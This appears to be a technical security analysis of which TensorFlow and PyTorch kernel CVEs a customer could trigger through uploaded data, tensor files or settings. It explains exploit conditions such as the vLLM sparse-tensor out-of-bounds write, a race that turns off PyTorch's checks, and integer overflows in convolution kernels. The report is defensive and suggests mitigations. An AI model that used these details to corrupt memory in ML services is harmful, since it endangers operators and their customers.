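The developers explain in SemanticDiff's *restore proper cuda assert behavior with DNDEBUG* that they made the fix because invalid reads and writes are mostly silent without the assertions. PyTorch reserves large blocks of GPU memory and divides them among its arrays, so an out-of-bounds address usually still belongs to the process and the hardware doesn't report an error.

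This mistake fits a data-only attack better than most TensorFlow flaws with CVE numbers, because one integer in the data would be enough to make the GPU read the wrong memory, even with an ordinary program and model.

The protection may also depend on the make of GPU. *Introduce TORCH_DISABLE_GPU_ASSERTS*, an older PyTorch change, keeps the assertions on by default for Nvidia's CUDA but turns them off for ROCm, AMD's equivalent. PyTorch is designed to run the same Python code on both, so if that default still applies, a service that moved from Nvidia to AMD chips could lose the check without changing its program.

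Even on Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch has not always had such checks. According to a reply in an older forum thread, *Why can scatter accept invalid indices?*, the GPU version of scatter did not check indices because checking each one was slow.

### Why text is safer than product numbers

Language models also use embedding tables, but a customer who supplies text for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can rarely cause an out-of-bounds lookup. A tokenizer first splits the text into pieces and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, the numbers run from 0 to 49,999, and the embedding table has a row for each.

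Strange text can't make the tokenizer produce number 50,000. The tokenizer represents an emoji or a string of nonsense with smaller pieces or an "unknown" token. If the customer types "50000", it treats the digits as text and looks up their ordinary token numbers. The labels are usually safe too, because the model is learning to predict tokens from the same vocabulary.

A mistake by the service could break this guarantee. For example, if an engineer added a marker to the tokenizer but forgot to add a row to the embedding table, any customer text containing the marker would trigger an out-of-bounds lookup. Pairing a model with the wrong tokenizer could cause the same error, although ordinary testing would probably reveal that quickly.

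Some models also have a second table, with a row for each position in the text. In BERT, an older language model, this table has 512 rows. A text with 513 tokens would need a row that doesn't exist, even though every token number is valid. Services normally prevent this by shortening or splitting long texts.

Tables of business data carry more risk because they often contain integers that look ready to use as indices. Suppose a shop uploads its purchase records to a service that trains a recommender, a model that suggests products. The simplest program would use each product number as a row number in an embedding table. If the highest product number in the first upload is 8,000, the program might create 8,001 rows, numbered 0 to 8,000. The shop's next new product, number 8,001, would be out of range.

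Missing values can cause the same problem. When pandas, a Python library for tables, converts a column of categories to integers, it gives blank cells the code −1. A program that passes these codes straight to an embedding would request row −1 for each blank cell. Labels can also be off by one. If customers rate products from 1 to 5 and the model's five classes are numbered from 0 to 4, every five-star rating is an invalid label.

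A careful service would build a dictionary that maps each known product to a row and everything else to a spare row. Hashing, another common method, scrambles the product number and takes the remainder after dividing by the table's size, so the result is always a valid row. With either method, the customer can still choose which row the model uses, but only from rows inside the table.

Without either precaution, a bad product number in a current version would normally cause one of the failures in the table above. An operator that lacks a proper check is more dangerous. If the service counted purchases of each product with an unpatched SparseBinCount, the same number might cause a write outside the array.

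## When is an unusual tensor shape enough?

An unusual shape in customer data can trigger a flaw if the pipeline doesn't correct it and the kernel doesn't check for it. The most plausible case is a dimension of zero, as in CVE-2023-25661, the transposed 3D convolution flaw from March 2023. Very large dimensions can also break a size calculation, sometimes before the machine runs out of memory. Some gradient-kernel CVEs require two contradictory shapes, which training data almost never produces because the framework derives both from the same forward pass.

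### Which odd shapes survive the pipeline

A customer can choose the length of a text or recording, the height and width of an image, and the number of labels on each example. Most pipelines then convert the examples to a standard shape. The table shows typical results for five unusual uploads.

| Upload | Initial shape | Typical preparation | Shape the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty string | 0 tokens | Pad to 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
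| A recording with no sound samples | 0 samples | Pad to the longest recording in the batch | Normal, unless the whole batch is empty |
| A one-pixel photo | 1 × 1 × 3 | Resize to 256 × 256 | 256 × 256 × 3 |
| A very long text | 1,000,000 tokens | Cut to 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| A photo with no objects marked | 0 × 4 (no boxes, four coordinates per box) | Often none | 0 × 4 |

The service is most likely to accept the photo without boxes, because it is often a legitimate training example. A model that finds shoes in photos should also train on some photos without shoes, and those have an empty list of boxes.

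Padding to a fixed length always removes a zero-length dimension, but padding to the longest example in the batch may not. For example, an empty recording alone in the last batch has nothing longer to be padded to. Padding to the longest example can also make a long example use more memory. A single text of a million tokens turns a batch of 32 into an array with 32 million positions, most of them padding.

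Truncation only sets a maximum length, so an empty text stays empty. Batching can catch some odd shapes, because stacking examples into one array normally requires them to have the same shape. A 1 × 1 photo among 256 × 256 photos would therefore cause an error before it reached the model. A batch of one wouldn't trigger this error because it has no other examples to match, and developers often use very small batches for large medical scans.

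An example can also become empty after it has passed a check for emptiness. When an operator slides a window over its input without padding, TensorFlow calculates the output size as follows, rounding up:

output = ⌈(input − window + 1) / stride⌉

According to *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), the relationship between input size, window, stride and output size is the same in all the common frameworks. It also applies to audio. A speech pipeline might use a window of 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, and move it 160 samples at a time. A clip then needs at least 400 samples to produce one window, so a 399-sample clip produces none.

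### CVE-2023-25661: a valid model and an empty input

The demonstration in GitLab's copy of the advisory builds a model with a single transposed 3D convolution layer, which has two 3 × 3 × 3 filters. The model normally processes the first input, which is one scan with 32 points in each direction and three channels (1 × 32 × 32 × 32 × 3). The second input has a width of zero instead of 32 and triggers a CHECK failure that aborts the process.

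The crash seems to come from a gradient kernel, even though the demonstration never computes a gradient. TensorFlow's documentation describes *tf.nn.conv3d_transpose* as the gradient of an ordinary 3D convolution, so the layer's forward pass can reuse the code for that gradient. Miggo traces the flaw to this code, in a kernel called Conv3DBackpropInput, and says the fix makes the kernel return early if it finds a zero dimension.

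If Miggo is right, the flaw might also have affected networks that contain only ordinary 3D convolutions. They would run this kernel only during training, to compute gradients. The advisory doesn't cover that case.

The demonstrated crash could occur in training only if the service used a TensorFlow version older than 2.11.1, a model with this layer, and a pipeline that doesn't resize or pad scans to fixed dimensions. Any earlier layers would also have to let the empty dimension through.

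The customer might only need to send a scan with too few slices, rather than an empty one. Many networks for medical scans first shrink the scan with pooling layers, then enlarge it again with transposed convolutions. Suppose a network has four pooling layers, each with a window of 2, a stride of 2 and no padding. By the formula above, 16 slices shrink to 8, 4, 2 and 1. But 8 slices shrink to 4, 2, 1 and 0, so the first transposed convolution would receive an empty array.

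A customer could send an eight-slice scan by accident, and a check for empty files would not catch it. But the crash would happen only if the last pooling layer, and any convolutions after it, returned an empty array instead of an error. The advisory includes no test of this route. Many services would also avoid the problem by cutting scans into fixed-size blocks and padding the thin ones, which they may already do to save GPU memory.

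### When a size no longer fits in 32 bits

A kernel that multiplies dimensions as signed 32-bit integers can overflow the same way the GIF decoder does, and the product typically wraps around to a wrong number. The table shows what happens near the limit of 2,147,483,647.

| Dimensions | True number of values | 32-bit result | Memory at 4 bytes per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46,340 × 46,340 | 2,147,395,600 | 2,147,395,600 | 8 GiB |
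| 46,341 × 46,341 | 2,147,488,281 | −2,147,479,015 | 8 GiB |
| 65,536 × 65,537 | 4,295,032,832 | 65,536 | 16 GiB |

A negative size often leads to an error or an immediate crash. The small positive result in the last row is more dangerous, because a kernel that reserved space for 65,536 values and then wrote four billion would overwrite whatever came after the array in memory.

Memory limits don't reliably prevent this. Many GPUs used for training have 80 GB or more, so an 8 GiB array fits easily. If each value takes one byte, as with raw pixels, the array reaches the 32-bit limit at 2 GiB. If the kernel uses the wrapped number to reserve memory, as in the last row, it may request far too little.

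A customer's upload can also be much smaller than the array that overflows. In a language model, the attention step scores every token against every other token, usually several times in parallel in separate "heads". With 16 heads, a text of 11,586 tokens (very roughly 9,000 words) produces more than 2³¹ scores. Cutting the text to 512 tokens reduces that to about four million. Newer attention code also tends to avoid storing all the scores at once.

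An older version of the CPU code for 3D convolution gradients, from TensorFlow (2016), contains a multiplication that looks vulnerable to this. To find where a patch of the scan begins in memory, it calculates:

position = (slice × height × width + row × width + column) × channels

All of these are 32-bit integers. A layer input of 512 × 512 × 512 with 16 channels has exactly 2³¹ values. The starting positions still fit at that size, but with a few more slices, the last ones would exceed the limit. The kernel adds gradient values at the calculated position, so if that position wrapped, the kernel could write outside the array.

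A customer could supply a scan of roughly this size. CT scanners commonly produce slices of 512 × 512 points, and a scan with 512 of these slices takes up only 256 MiB at two bytes per point. The model's first layer could then turn the scan's single channel into 16.

Whether memory would run out first depends partly on the stride. The kernel needs temporary space for a filter-sized patch at every output position. With a 3 × 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 1, that comes to:

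512³ × 27 × 16 × 4 bytes = 216 GiB

Many machines would fail at that point. With a stride of 2 in each direction, the output has an eighth as many positions, so the kernel needs 27 GiB, which an ordinary server can provide. The code has a method that uses less memory, but switches to it only when the temporary space exceeds about 25 times the combined size of the input, filter and output gradient. With 16 output channels, neither example reaches that threshold.

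This possible overflow is an inference from the code, not a documented vulnerability, and later versions may have removed it. It would also affect only CPUs, while most services would train a large 3D network on GPUs, which use different code.

Even if memory runs out first, the customer may still have stopped the training job. TensorFlow can report a failed memory request as an ordinary error, but the operating system sometimes kills the process instead. A limit on decoded size, as for GIFs, would help against both problems if it accounted for the larger arrays the model creates.

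### Can data make gradient shapes disagree?

Training uses gradient kernels that prediction normally doesn't, so a training service exposes more native code. But many reproducers for these kernels pass combinations of tensor shapes that ordinary training would not create.

CVE-2023-25664 is the heap buffer overflow in AvgPoolGrad, the gradient of average pooling. According to TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.AvgPoolGrad*, the operator takes the shape of the original input and the gradient for the pooled output. The reproducer in GitHub's advisory gives the original shape as 11 × 9 × 78 × 9 and the gradient as 16 × 16 × 16 × 16, so the gradient covers 16 images but the original batch had only 11. The height and width also conflict, because a stride of 128 in both directions would shrink each 9 × 78 image to a single point, while the gradient has 16 × 16 points per image.

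In real training, both inputs to the gradient operator come from automatic differentiation, which works backwards through a model and adds the gradient operators. The rule for average pooling in TensorFlow (2015) measures the shape of the forward operator's input and copies that operator's window, stride and padding. The gradient has one number for each value in the forward output, so it has the output's shape.

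Odd data changes the shapes of the original input and the gradient together, so an upload can't give the gradient 16 images when the forward pass had 11. If the last batch has only one photo, the input and the gradient both cover one image. If a photo with a height of zero reaches the pooling layer, the pooled output and its gradient both have a height of zero.

CVE-2021-29576 is even further from ordinary training. The reproducer in GitHub's *Heap buffer overflow in `MaxPool3DGradGrad`* (2021) pairs an original input of 11 examples with an output and a gradient that each contain only one. The window and stride are both 1, so actual pooling would have returned 11 examples.

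Most training never runs MaxPool3DGradGrad, which is the gradient of MaxPool3DGrad, itself the gradient of 3D max pooling. Programs need it only for second derivatives, which some specialised methods use, such as those that penalise steep gradients. Even then, TensorFlow's gradient rule passes on the input and output from the original pooling step, so their shapes match.

GitHub attributes the flaw to a missing check. The kernel sets up its pooling parameters in a separate function, which tests them with OP_REQUIRES. If a test fails, that function returns early, but the kernel doesn't check whether the setup succeeded and continues with invalid parameters. Data alone probably couldn't trigger this flaw either, because the forward pooling operator receives the same input and settings and would normally reject them first.

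A mistake in the service's own program could make the shapes inconsistent. For example, a developer might write a custom gradient function that assumes every batch has 32 images. If a customer sent 33 photos, the last batch would contain one image, but the function would return a gradient for 32. That resembles the AvgPoolGrad reproducer, although TensorFlow might catch the error before it reached a vulnerable kernel. A bug in another gradient operator could have a similar effect.

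Automatic differentiation doesn't protect against a shape that is odd but consistent. If a scan has no slices, its gradient has none either, and the gradient kernel must handle both. Whether it fails depends on the calculation. One example is the division by zero in 3D convolution gradients, CVE-2021-29522. GitHub's *Division by 0 in `Conv3DBackprop*`* gives code for the divisor that amounts to:

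divisor = O × D + F × D + O × F

O is the number of output positions, D is the number of output channels and F is the number of values in one filter. An empty scan makes O zero, but F × D stays nonzero. For a 3 × 3 × 3 filter with 16 input channels and 16 output channels, F × D is 432 × 16 = 6,912, so the division works normally.

The divisor can be zero only if the filter is empty or has no output channels, and both reproducers specify such a filter. According to GitHub's advisory, an attacker who "controls the input sizes" can trigger the flaw, but those sizes would have to include the filter's, so a customer who controls only the scan can't trigger it.

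### Shape inference and eager mode

TensorFlow can detect some bad shapes before it runs a kernel. When developers register an operator, they can attach a shape function, which works out the output's shape from the inputs' shapes. The example in TensorFlow's guide to adding operators only gives the output the same shape as the input, but other shape functions also reject incompatible inputs. TensorFlow usually runs these functions through a graph before any training data arrives, a process called shape inference.

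Eager mode skips these functions. According to TensorFlow's security policy, the impact "should be low" because an attacker would need to control the model, which already amounts to running code. That is a good argument when the trigger is a bad attribute or a malformed filter, but it doesn't cover shapes that come from data. In CVE-2023-25661, for example, the model is harmless and the attacker controls only its input.

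The demonstration of that flaw doesn't show whether shape inference would have helped, because it runs the two inputs differently. It passes the valid input to `predict`, which normally compiles the model into a graph, but passes the empty input directly to the model, which then normally runs in eager mode.

Shape inference would often miss the problem anyway, because it can only check known dimensions. In TensorFlow's tests for matrix multiplication, the shape function rejects a 2 × 5 matrix multiplied by a 3 × 4 matrix, because 5 and 3 don't match. It accepts a 2 × 3 matrix multiplied by one with three rows and an unknown number of columns, and marks the output's width as unknown too.

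A service that accepts scans of any size would usually leave their dimensions unknown in the graph. A zero dimension would then appear only when the data arrived, after shape inference had finished, so the kernel would have to catch it. The kernel's checks run in both modes. For example, the kernels for convolution gradients call a TensorFlow function that verifies the dimensions of the input, filter and output when the operator runs.

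TensorFlow's conclusion about eager mode is therefore more convincing than its reasoning. Eager mode skips shape inference, but for data with variable dimensions, that check often wouldn't have worked anyway. Skipping it matters more when the service has declared fixed dimensions. A graph declared to take 256 × 256 photos can reject a photo of another size at the input, while the same model in eager mode might pass it on to the kernels.

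TensorFlow's policy recommends against using eager mode to serve finished models, but doesn't give the same advice for training. Keras' standard training function, `fit`, uses a graph by default. A hand-written training loop runs eagerly unless the developer compiles it. PyTorch also runs operators eagerly by default, so a PyTorch service depends on checks in its own pipeline, in the Python functions it calls and in the kernels.

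## What changes when customers upload tensors instead of text, images or tables?

A customer who uploads a tensor can choose its number type, its dimensions and, if it is sparse, the position of every value. With text, photos or tables, the service's own code sets most of these, so accepting tensors lets customers reach more kernel flaws. For example, a malformed tensor sent to vLLM, a program for running language models, could make PyTorch write outside an array (CVE-2025-62164).

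### What a tensor file contains

A serialized tensor is a tensor saved as bytes that another program can load. The table compares uploading one with uploading text to a service that trains a language model.

| Property | Customer uploads text | Customer uploads a PyTorch tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Number type | Service's program | Customer |
| Number of dimensions | Service's program | Customer |
| Length | Customer, up to the service's limit | Customer |
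| Numbers per token | The model | Customer |
| Dense or sparse storage | Service's program | Customer |
| Positions of the values | Service's program | Customer, if the tensor is sparse |

The last column applies until the service checks or changes the tensor.

Even a dense tensor includes more than its numbers. In an older copy of PyTorch's loading code, the file also supplies a starting point within the stored numbers, the dimensions, and the strides (the distances in memory between neighbouring entries). With a stride of zero, a file can store one row that loads as a million identical rows. These take little memory until an operator copies them out in full.

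A sparse tensor file contains a list of positions as well as values. PyTorch's *torch.sparse* recommends sparse storage for data that is mostly zeros, such as the connections in a graph. Shopping records are another natural use. A table of 100,000 shoppers and 50,000 products has five billion cells, which would take 20 GB at four bytes each. If each shopper has bought 20 products, a sparse version needs only two million values and their positions, or about 40 MB, so a customer would have a good reason to upload that version instead.

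PyTorch saves tensors using pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions to run code. Setting `weights_only=True` in `torch.load`, PyTorch's loading function, is meant to block those instructions, but it doesn't make the tensor's contents trustworthy.

The loader can also be vulnerable. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt memory during loading even with `weights_only=True`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24747 pytorch* (2026) lists 2.10.0 as the fixed version. In earlier versions, a service that inspected the tensor only after loading it could not have prevented the corruption.

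### The out-of-bounds write in vLLM

vLLM lets users skip the tokenizer and the embedding lookup by sending the embeddings themselves, called prompt embeddings. This also removes the tokenizer's protection against invalid numbers. In Dynamo, Nvidia's system for serving models, the part that receives the request checks only the upload's text encoding and size before passing it on, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*.

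Embeddings take up much more space than token numbers. A developer who proposed a change to vLLM suggested sparse tensors as one way to shrink uploads, and noted that vLLM failed on them because it never converted them to dense form. The conversion that later caused the vulnerability therefore also prevented ordinary failures.

The code in OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026) processes an upload in four steps:

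1. It decodes the request's text into bytes.
2. It loads the bytes with `torch.load`, using `weights_only=True`, into ordinary memory rather than a GPU's.
3. It checks that the result is a tensor with one of three floating-point types.
4. It calls `to_dense()`, which converts a sparse tensor to an ordinary array.

None of these steps checks the positions. To convert a sparse tensor, PyTorch creates an array with the declared dimensions and, as in EditDistance, turns each value's coordinates into a single position in memory. For a prompt of 10 tokens, numbered 0 to 9, PyTorch would write a value listed for token 10 past the end of the array, and a value listed for a negative token number before the start.

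An attacker has more control here than in EditDistance, because `to_dense()` writes a value from the uploaded file instead of an edit distance. The CVE Program's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) classifies the flaw partly as a "write-what-where condition", which means an attacker may be able to choose both what is written and where.

The record lists versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1 as affected. The severity score of 8.8 is based on a network attacker with low privileges and a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* gives the same score but describes the route as unauthenticated. If a server required no authentication, the score for it would be 9.8.

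A crash is more certain than code execution, which the advisory describes only as a possibility. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in November 2025.

The CVE record lists only vLLM as affected, although the bad write happens inside PyTorch. The flaw therefore doesn't count toward PyTorch's CVE total, even though an ordinary PyTorch program could contain the same mistake.

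### What PyTorch's sparse-tensor checks do

PyTorch can check whether the parts of a sparse tensor are consistent. For the format in the vLLM example, which lists every coordinate, this includes checking that each position lies inside the declared dimensions.

PyTorch also has compressed formats, which need more checks. In one of them, CSR, each value has a column number, and a separate list of row boundaries shows which values belong to which row. PyTorch's *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* gives an example with these parts:

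- Row boundaries: 0, 1, 3
- Column numbers: 0, 1
- Values: 1, 2

The boundaries assign one value to row 0 and two to row 1, but there are only two values in total. With the checks on, PyTorch raises an error. Without them, a kernel that relied on the last boundary could read past the end of both lists. The checks can also require the column numbers in each row to be sorted and distinct, according to an error message in PyTorch's *Add check-sparse-tensor-invariants flag to Context*.

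These checks take time because PyTorch has to read every position. For the shopping table, that means reading four million numbers, compared with two to check its dimensions. A comment in the older loading code describes the check for compressed tensors as an "expensive traversal" that may also require copying data from another device, such as a GPU.

PyTorch's current documentation describes the checks as off by default. The vLLM advisory attributes this default to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0, but PyTorch's *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants*, in the version 2.2 documentation, already describes them as off. The older loader was an exception because, after building each sparse tensor without checks, it validated all of them before returning.

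PyTorch 2.8.0 removed that exception. Its release notes list the change under "Performance" and describe it as skipping validation when loading sparse tensors from external storage. A service could have lost this protection by upgrading PyTorch, without changing its own code.

Speed may not be the only reason the checks are off. When a developer turned them on for PyTorch's tests, 4,293 tests failed and 2,744 produced errors. These results suggest that turning on the checks for everyone would have broken programs that seemed to work. They don't show that thousands of tests accessed memory out of bounds, because some of the messages concerned the order of the column numbers or how arrays were stored. The commit message calls this account outdated, since later changes addressed the problems.

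### Why vLLM needed several fixes

vLLM's first fix did not fully solve the problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), it only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so a server that turned them back on was still vulnerable. A later fix added the sparse-tensor check, but NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes how simultaneous requests could get around it.

| CVE | Affected vLLM versions | Problem | Severity |
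|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-62164 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | No check on sparse positions | 8.8 |
| 2026-56340 | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | Still no check if the server enables prompt embeddings | 7.5 |
| 2026-73557 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | Simultaneous requests can turn off the check | 6.3 (CVSS version 4) |

The third flaw arises because PyTorch uses one setting for the whole process. Imagine two requests, A and B, in different threads:

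1. A records that the checks are off, then turns them on.
2. B records that the checks are on and leaves them on.
3. A finishes and restores the setting it recorded, which is off.
4. B loads its tensor without any checks.

vLLM now uses a lock so that only one thread at a time can change the setting and load a tensor.

It also limits memory use, because a consistent sparse tensor can still be enormous in dense form. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a 2.6 KB upload that declares dimensions of 30,000 × 30,000 and needs 3.4 GiB after conversion. A tensor with one value and dimensions of 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ would also pass the consistency checks but need 4 TiB at four bytes per number.

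vLLM therefore calculates the dense size before converting a tensor. Before loading the file, it also adds up the unpacked sizes of everything inside, because a few megabytes of compressed zeros can expand to many gigabytes. A limit on upload size alone would catch neither problem.

Dense uploads can also cause crashes. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and advises enabling the feature only for trusted users. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) describes a related crash, CVE-2025-62372, caused by embeddings uploaded to multimodal models.

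### Which parts would exist in a training service?

vLLM runs finished models, but the vulnerable steps could also occur in training. For example, a hospital that doesn't want to share its patients' notes might turn each note into an embedding and upload the embeddings to a service that trains a classifier. The service would load the file with `torch.load` and might call `to_dense()` so that it could handle sparse and dense uploads in the same way. Both functions work the same in training as in vLLM.

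The out-of-bounds write doesn't depend on the web request, text encoding or prompt, which are specific to vLLM. A training service would be exposed if it used PyTorch 2.8.0 or a later version that doesn't check sparse tensors when loading them, accepted sparse tensors, and converted them without turning on the checks itself. Rejecting sparse tensors would stop the attack before the conversion, and would rarely inconvenience a customer with ordinary text embeddings, which normally contain few zeros.

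The race between requests is less likely in training. PyTorch's standard data loader usually does parallel work in separate processes, each with its own copy of the setting, so one worker can't turn off another's checks. But the service has to make sure the checks are on in every worker that loads a customer's file. A service that uses threads instead of processes could have the same race as vLLM.

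vLLM's advisory extends the impact to "any instance that deserializes untrusted/model-provided payloads". That is too broad if it means every program that loads a customer's tensor, because the demonstrated write also requires a sparse tensor and an operator that uses its positions. None of the vLLM records describes an attack on a training service.

### The same kind of flaw in TensorFlow

TensorFlow represents a sparse tensor as three ordinary tensors, which hold its positions, values and dimensions. SparseAdd adds two sparse tensors, so it receives six ordinary ones. CIRCL's *Incomplete validation in `SparseAdd`* (2021) describes CVE-2021-29609, in which the kernel makes many checks on these inputs but doesn't reject empty tensors or check that the table of positions has one column for each dimension.

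For example, the positions might have three columns while the list of dimensions has only two entries. A kernel that used the column count to loop over the dimensions would try to access a third entry that doesn't exist. The record describes two possible results, a null-pointer crash and a write outside heap memory. TensorFlow fixed the flaw in version 2.5.0 and in updates to four older series.

GitHub scored the flaw at 5.3 and NVD at 7.8. Both assumed a local attacker with low privileges, but GitHub considered the attack harder and the damage smaller. Neither score covers a service that lets a remote customer supply all three parts of a sparse tensor.

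Even that service might be protected, because TensorFlow's usual Python class for sparse tensors, `tf.SparseTensor`, compares the number of columns with the number of dimensions when both are known. A mismatch could get past this check if the program built a graph without declaring those sizes or called the raw operator directly.

Customers have less control when TensorFlow's own record parser builds the sparse tensor. Its simplest option for this, `VarLenFeature`, reads a list of any length from each record. If three shoppers have the tags "red, wool", none, and "blue", the parser produces:

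- Positions: (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0)
- Values: "red", "wool", "blue"
- Dimensions: 3 × 2

The customer chooses the tags and how many there are, while the parser creates the positions. The parser always uses two columns and two dimensions, so an unusual record can't cause the mismatch in SparseAdd.

The missing check for empty tensors is harder to rule out. If every shopper left the tags blank, the parser would produce no positions or values, but the list of dimensions would still have two entries. Sparse tensors with no values are common in ordinary programs, so the crash probably requires something rarer, such as an empty list of dimensions. It's unclear from the record which of the six tensors has to be empty.

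Another option, `SparseFeature`, gives the customer more control because it reads the positions from the record. The service's code still sets the dimensions, but a customer could list position 40 when the declared size is 10. This could trigger a flaw if neither the parser nor the operator that used the tensor checked the range, though it wouldn't cause the column mismatch in SparseAdd.

TensorFlow's maintainers consider the Protocol Buffers format of these records safe for untrusted input, but that judgment concerns parsing the file, and a number read from it may still be unsafe to use as an index.

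### A demonstration that needs code

Red Hat's *[Security] PyTorch Sparse CSR Tensor Security Vulnerability Demonstration* describes an out-of-bounds access in PyTorch's sparse matrix multiplication. The demonstration creates a valid 1×5 sparse matrix with values in columns 0 and 1. It then changes those column numbers to 150 and 200 and multiplies the matrix by a dense one with five rows. The kernel uses the column numbers to choose rows of the dense matrix, so it tries to access rows 150 and 200, which don't exist.

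This demonstration fails the data-only test because a customer who uploads a file can't change an array in the service's memory after the program has created it.

PyTorch's checks are off by default, so there was normally no validation for the ticket's "validation bypass" to bypass. The code in the ticket also doesn't show the claimed out-of-bounds write or possible code execution. In this kind of multiplication, changing a column number normally changes where the kernel reads, not where it writes the result.

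The weakness could still matter to a service that accepts sparse tensors. According to Red Hat's *[Security] Advanced Out-of-Bounds Bypassing Dimension Checks in SpmmReduceKernel.cpp*, the kernel checks that the two matrices have compatible dimensions, but not that the column numbers are in range. A customer might therefore put column 150 in the uploaded file from the start. If the service loaded the file without checks and then used this multiplication, the same out-of-bounds read could occur.

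Neither ticket demonstrates that route. The route is most plausible in a service that trains on customers' graphs, such as networks of payments between accounts, because developers often store a graph's connections as a sparse matrix and multiply by it during training.

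## What do the CVEs mean for a service that accepts only customer data?

Most operator CVEs describe attacks that customers of such a service can't carry out. The remaining risk depends on the file formats the service accepts and the settings it lets customers change. Public lists of exploited vulnerabilities include no TensorFlow or PyTorch operator CVEs. Updating the framework is still worthwhile, partly because one update usually takes less work than showing that each flaw is harmless.

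### Four services compared

The services in this table are hypothetical, but they have ordinary designs. Each runs a fixed program on whatever data the customer sends.

| Service | What the customer sends | Flaws still in reach | Likely worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fine-tuning | JSONL files of prompts and answers | A few involving empty or very long texts | A failed training job |
| Image classification | Photos and class names | Mostly bugs in file decoders | Memory corruption, possibly code execution |
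| Product recommendation | Tables of shopper and product numbers | Flaws in operators that look up, count or group rows | A crash, or a write outside an array in an unpatched version |
| Classification of embeddings | PyTorch tensor files | Flaws in tensor loading and sparse operators | A write outside an array, possibly code execution |

JSONL is a text format with one record per line. The tokenizer converts each prompt and answer into valid row numbers for the embedding table, so the customer mainly controls the length of the sequence. Empty answers could still spoil the customer's own model. Training programs often exclude the prompt from the loss, so a batch of empty answers may leave no tokens to average. PyTorch's standard classification loss then divides zero by zero and returns NaN, without any invalid memory access.

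The text service would be less safe if its JSONL records could include token IDs, because the customer's integers would go directly to the embedding lookup. Customers might want this option to save processing time.

For the image service, the decoder is the main concern, because it reads the customer's bytes before anything has standardised them. The service can run the decoder in a sandbox without access to the network or other customers' files, and have it return plain pixels. The training program should still check the size of the result, since an attacker who took over the decoder could return an array of any shape.

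The recommendation service can avoid most index flaws by mapping product numbers to rows with a dictionary. If it instead creates a row for every number up to the highest one, a customer can exhaust its memory without exploiting any CVE. With 64 four-byte values per row, a product numbered 2,000,000,000 would require a table of about 512 GB.

The embedding service gives customers the most control, but a simpler file format would remove much of it. PyTorch's maintainers recommend safetensors as the safest but most restrictive way to share model weights. The format stores dense arrays, so customers can't supply false positions for a sparse tensor. If the service also requires 32-bit floating-point numbers and exactly 768 columns, customers control only the number of rows and the values in them.

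### Customer settings can give away control of the model

Many training services let customers adjust the model or the training process. Each adjustment can set an attribute, fill a parameter tensor or change which operators run, so it gives the customer partial control over the model.

| Option | What it changes | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | The target of the resize and the shapes in later layers | Integer overflow if it is too large, or empty arrays after pooling if it is too small |
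| Sequence length | The longest text that reaches the model | A missing row in the position table, or enormous attention arrays |
| Step between audio windows | The `stride` attribute of AudioSpectrogram | Division by zero (CVE-2023-25666) |
| Number of classes | The size of the model's output | With zero classes, one condition for two memory errors in CTC loss (CVE-2021-29613) |
| Loss type | Which loss operators run | Any flaw in the chosen operators |

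Letting customers choose a setting doesn't necessarily expose every flaw that involves it. For instance, a pooling window of zero triggers a division by zero in AvgPoolGrad under XLA (CVE-2023-25669). But during training, the forward pooling operator receives that window first and may reject it before the gradient operator runs.

A service is easier to secure if customers choose settings from a short list than if they can enter any number. If the service offers image sizes of 128, 256 and 512 pixels, its engineers can test all three. They also need to test combinations of options, such as the smallest image with the largest number of pooling layers. The service must enforce these limits on its own server, because customers can bypass a web form by sending requests directly.

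Customers' data can also affect model settings that the service doesn't let them see or choose. Suppose a program calculates the number of classes as the highest label plus one. If every label in a customer's file is −1, a common code for a missing value, the model will have zero classes.

### IBM's "specially-crafted request"

IBM and TensorFlow's maintainers take very different views of who can trigger these flaws. IBM often says a remote attacker could exploit TensorFlow flaws in its products by sending a "specially-crafted request". TensorFlow's policy says that to count as a vulnerability, a flaw must be exploitable through a benign, production-grade model.

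IBM's June 2023 *Security Bulletin* for Watson Discovery, a product for searching and analysing documents, lists 18 of the 21 TensorFlow flaws from March 2023 and scores all 18 as network attacks. IBM does not describe how a request to Watson Discovery would reach the vulnerable code for any of them.

One example is the crash in ParallelConcat, which IBM says an attacker could cause with a request "using the `shape` parameter". But `shape` is an attribute of the operator, so a request could change it only if Watson Discovery copied a value from the request into the model's settings.

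IBM probably compiled the list from the software packages in the product, without checking which flaws an attacker could reach. The list includes the flaws in the Print operator and the graph-conversion tool tfg-translate. By the test this report applied to the March batch, 11 of the 18 flaws IBM listed require control of the model, five are unclear and two are reachable in some pipelines. Those two involve very long GIF animations and 3D convolution, neither of which is an obvious part of document search.

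IBM's disclaimer supports this reading. IBM updates its record of the components in each product, addresses the vulnerabilities it finds in them, and makes customers responsible for assessing the impact.

Three other IBM bulletins also list flaws without tracing a path to them:

- IBM's *Security Bulletin* for Watson Machine Learning (2021) uses the "specially-crafted request" wording for all 23 of its TensorFlow flaws. To trigger one of them, someone has to alter a saved model file. For another, IBM describes a remote attacker but gives a severity score that assumes local access.
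- IBM's *Security Bulletin* for Maximo AI Service (2026) includes a PyTorch crash that can occur when a program never calls `profiler.stop()`. A customer can't remove that line by uploading data.
- IBM's *Security Bulletin* for Watson Speech Services covers the PyTorch pooling flaw CVE-2025-2953. The only connection it gives to the product is that PyTorch is "used in our service runtimes".

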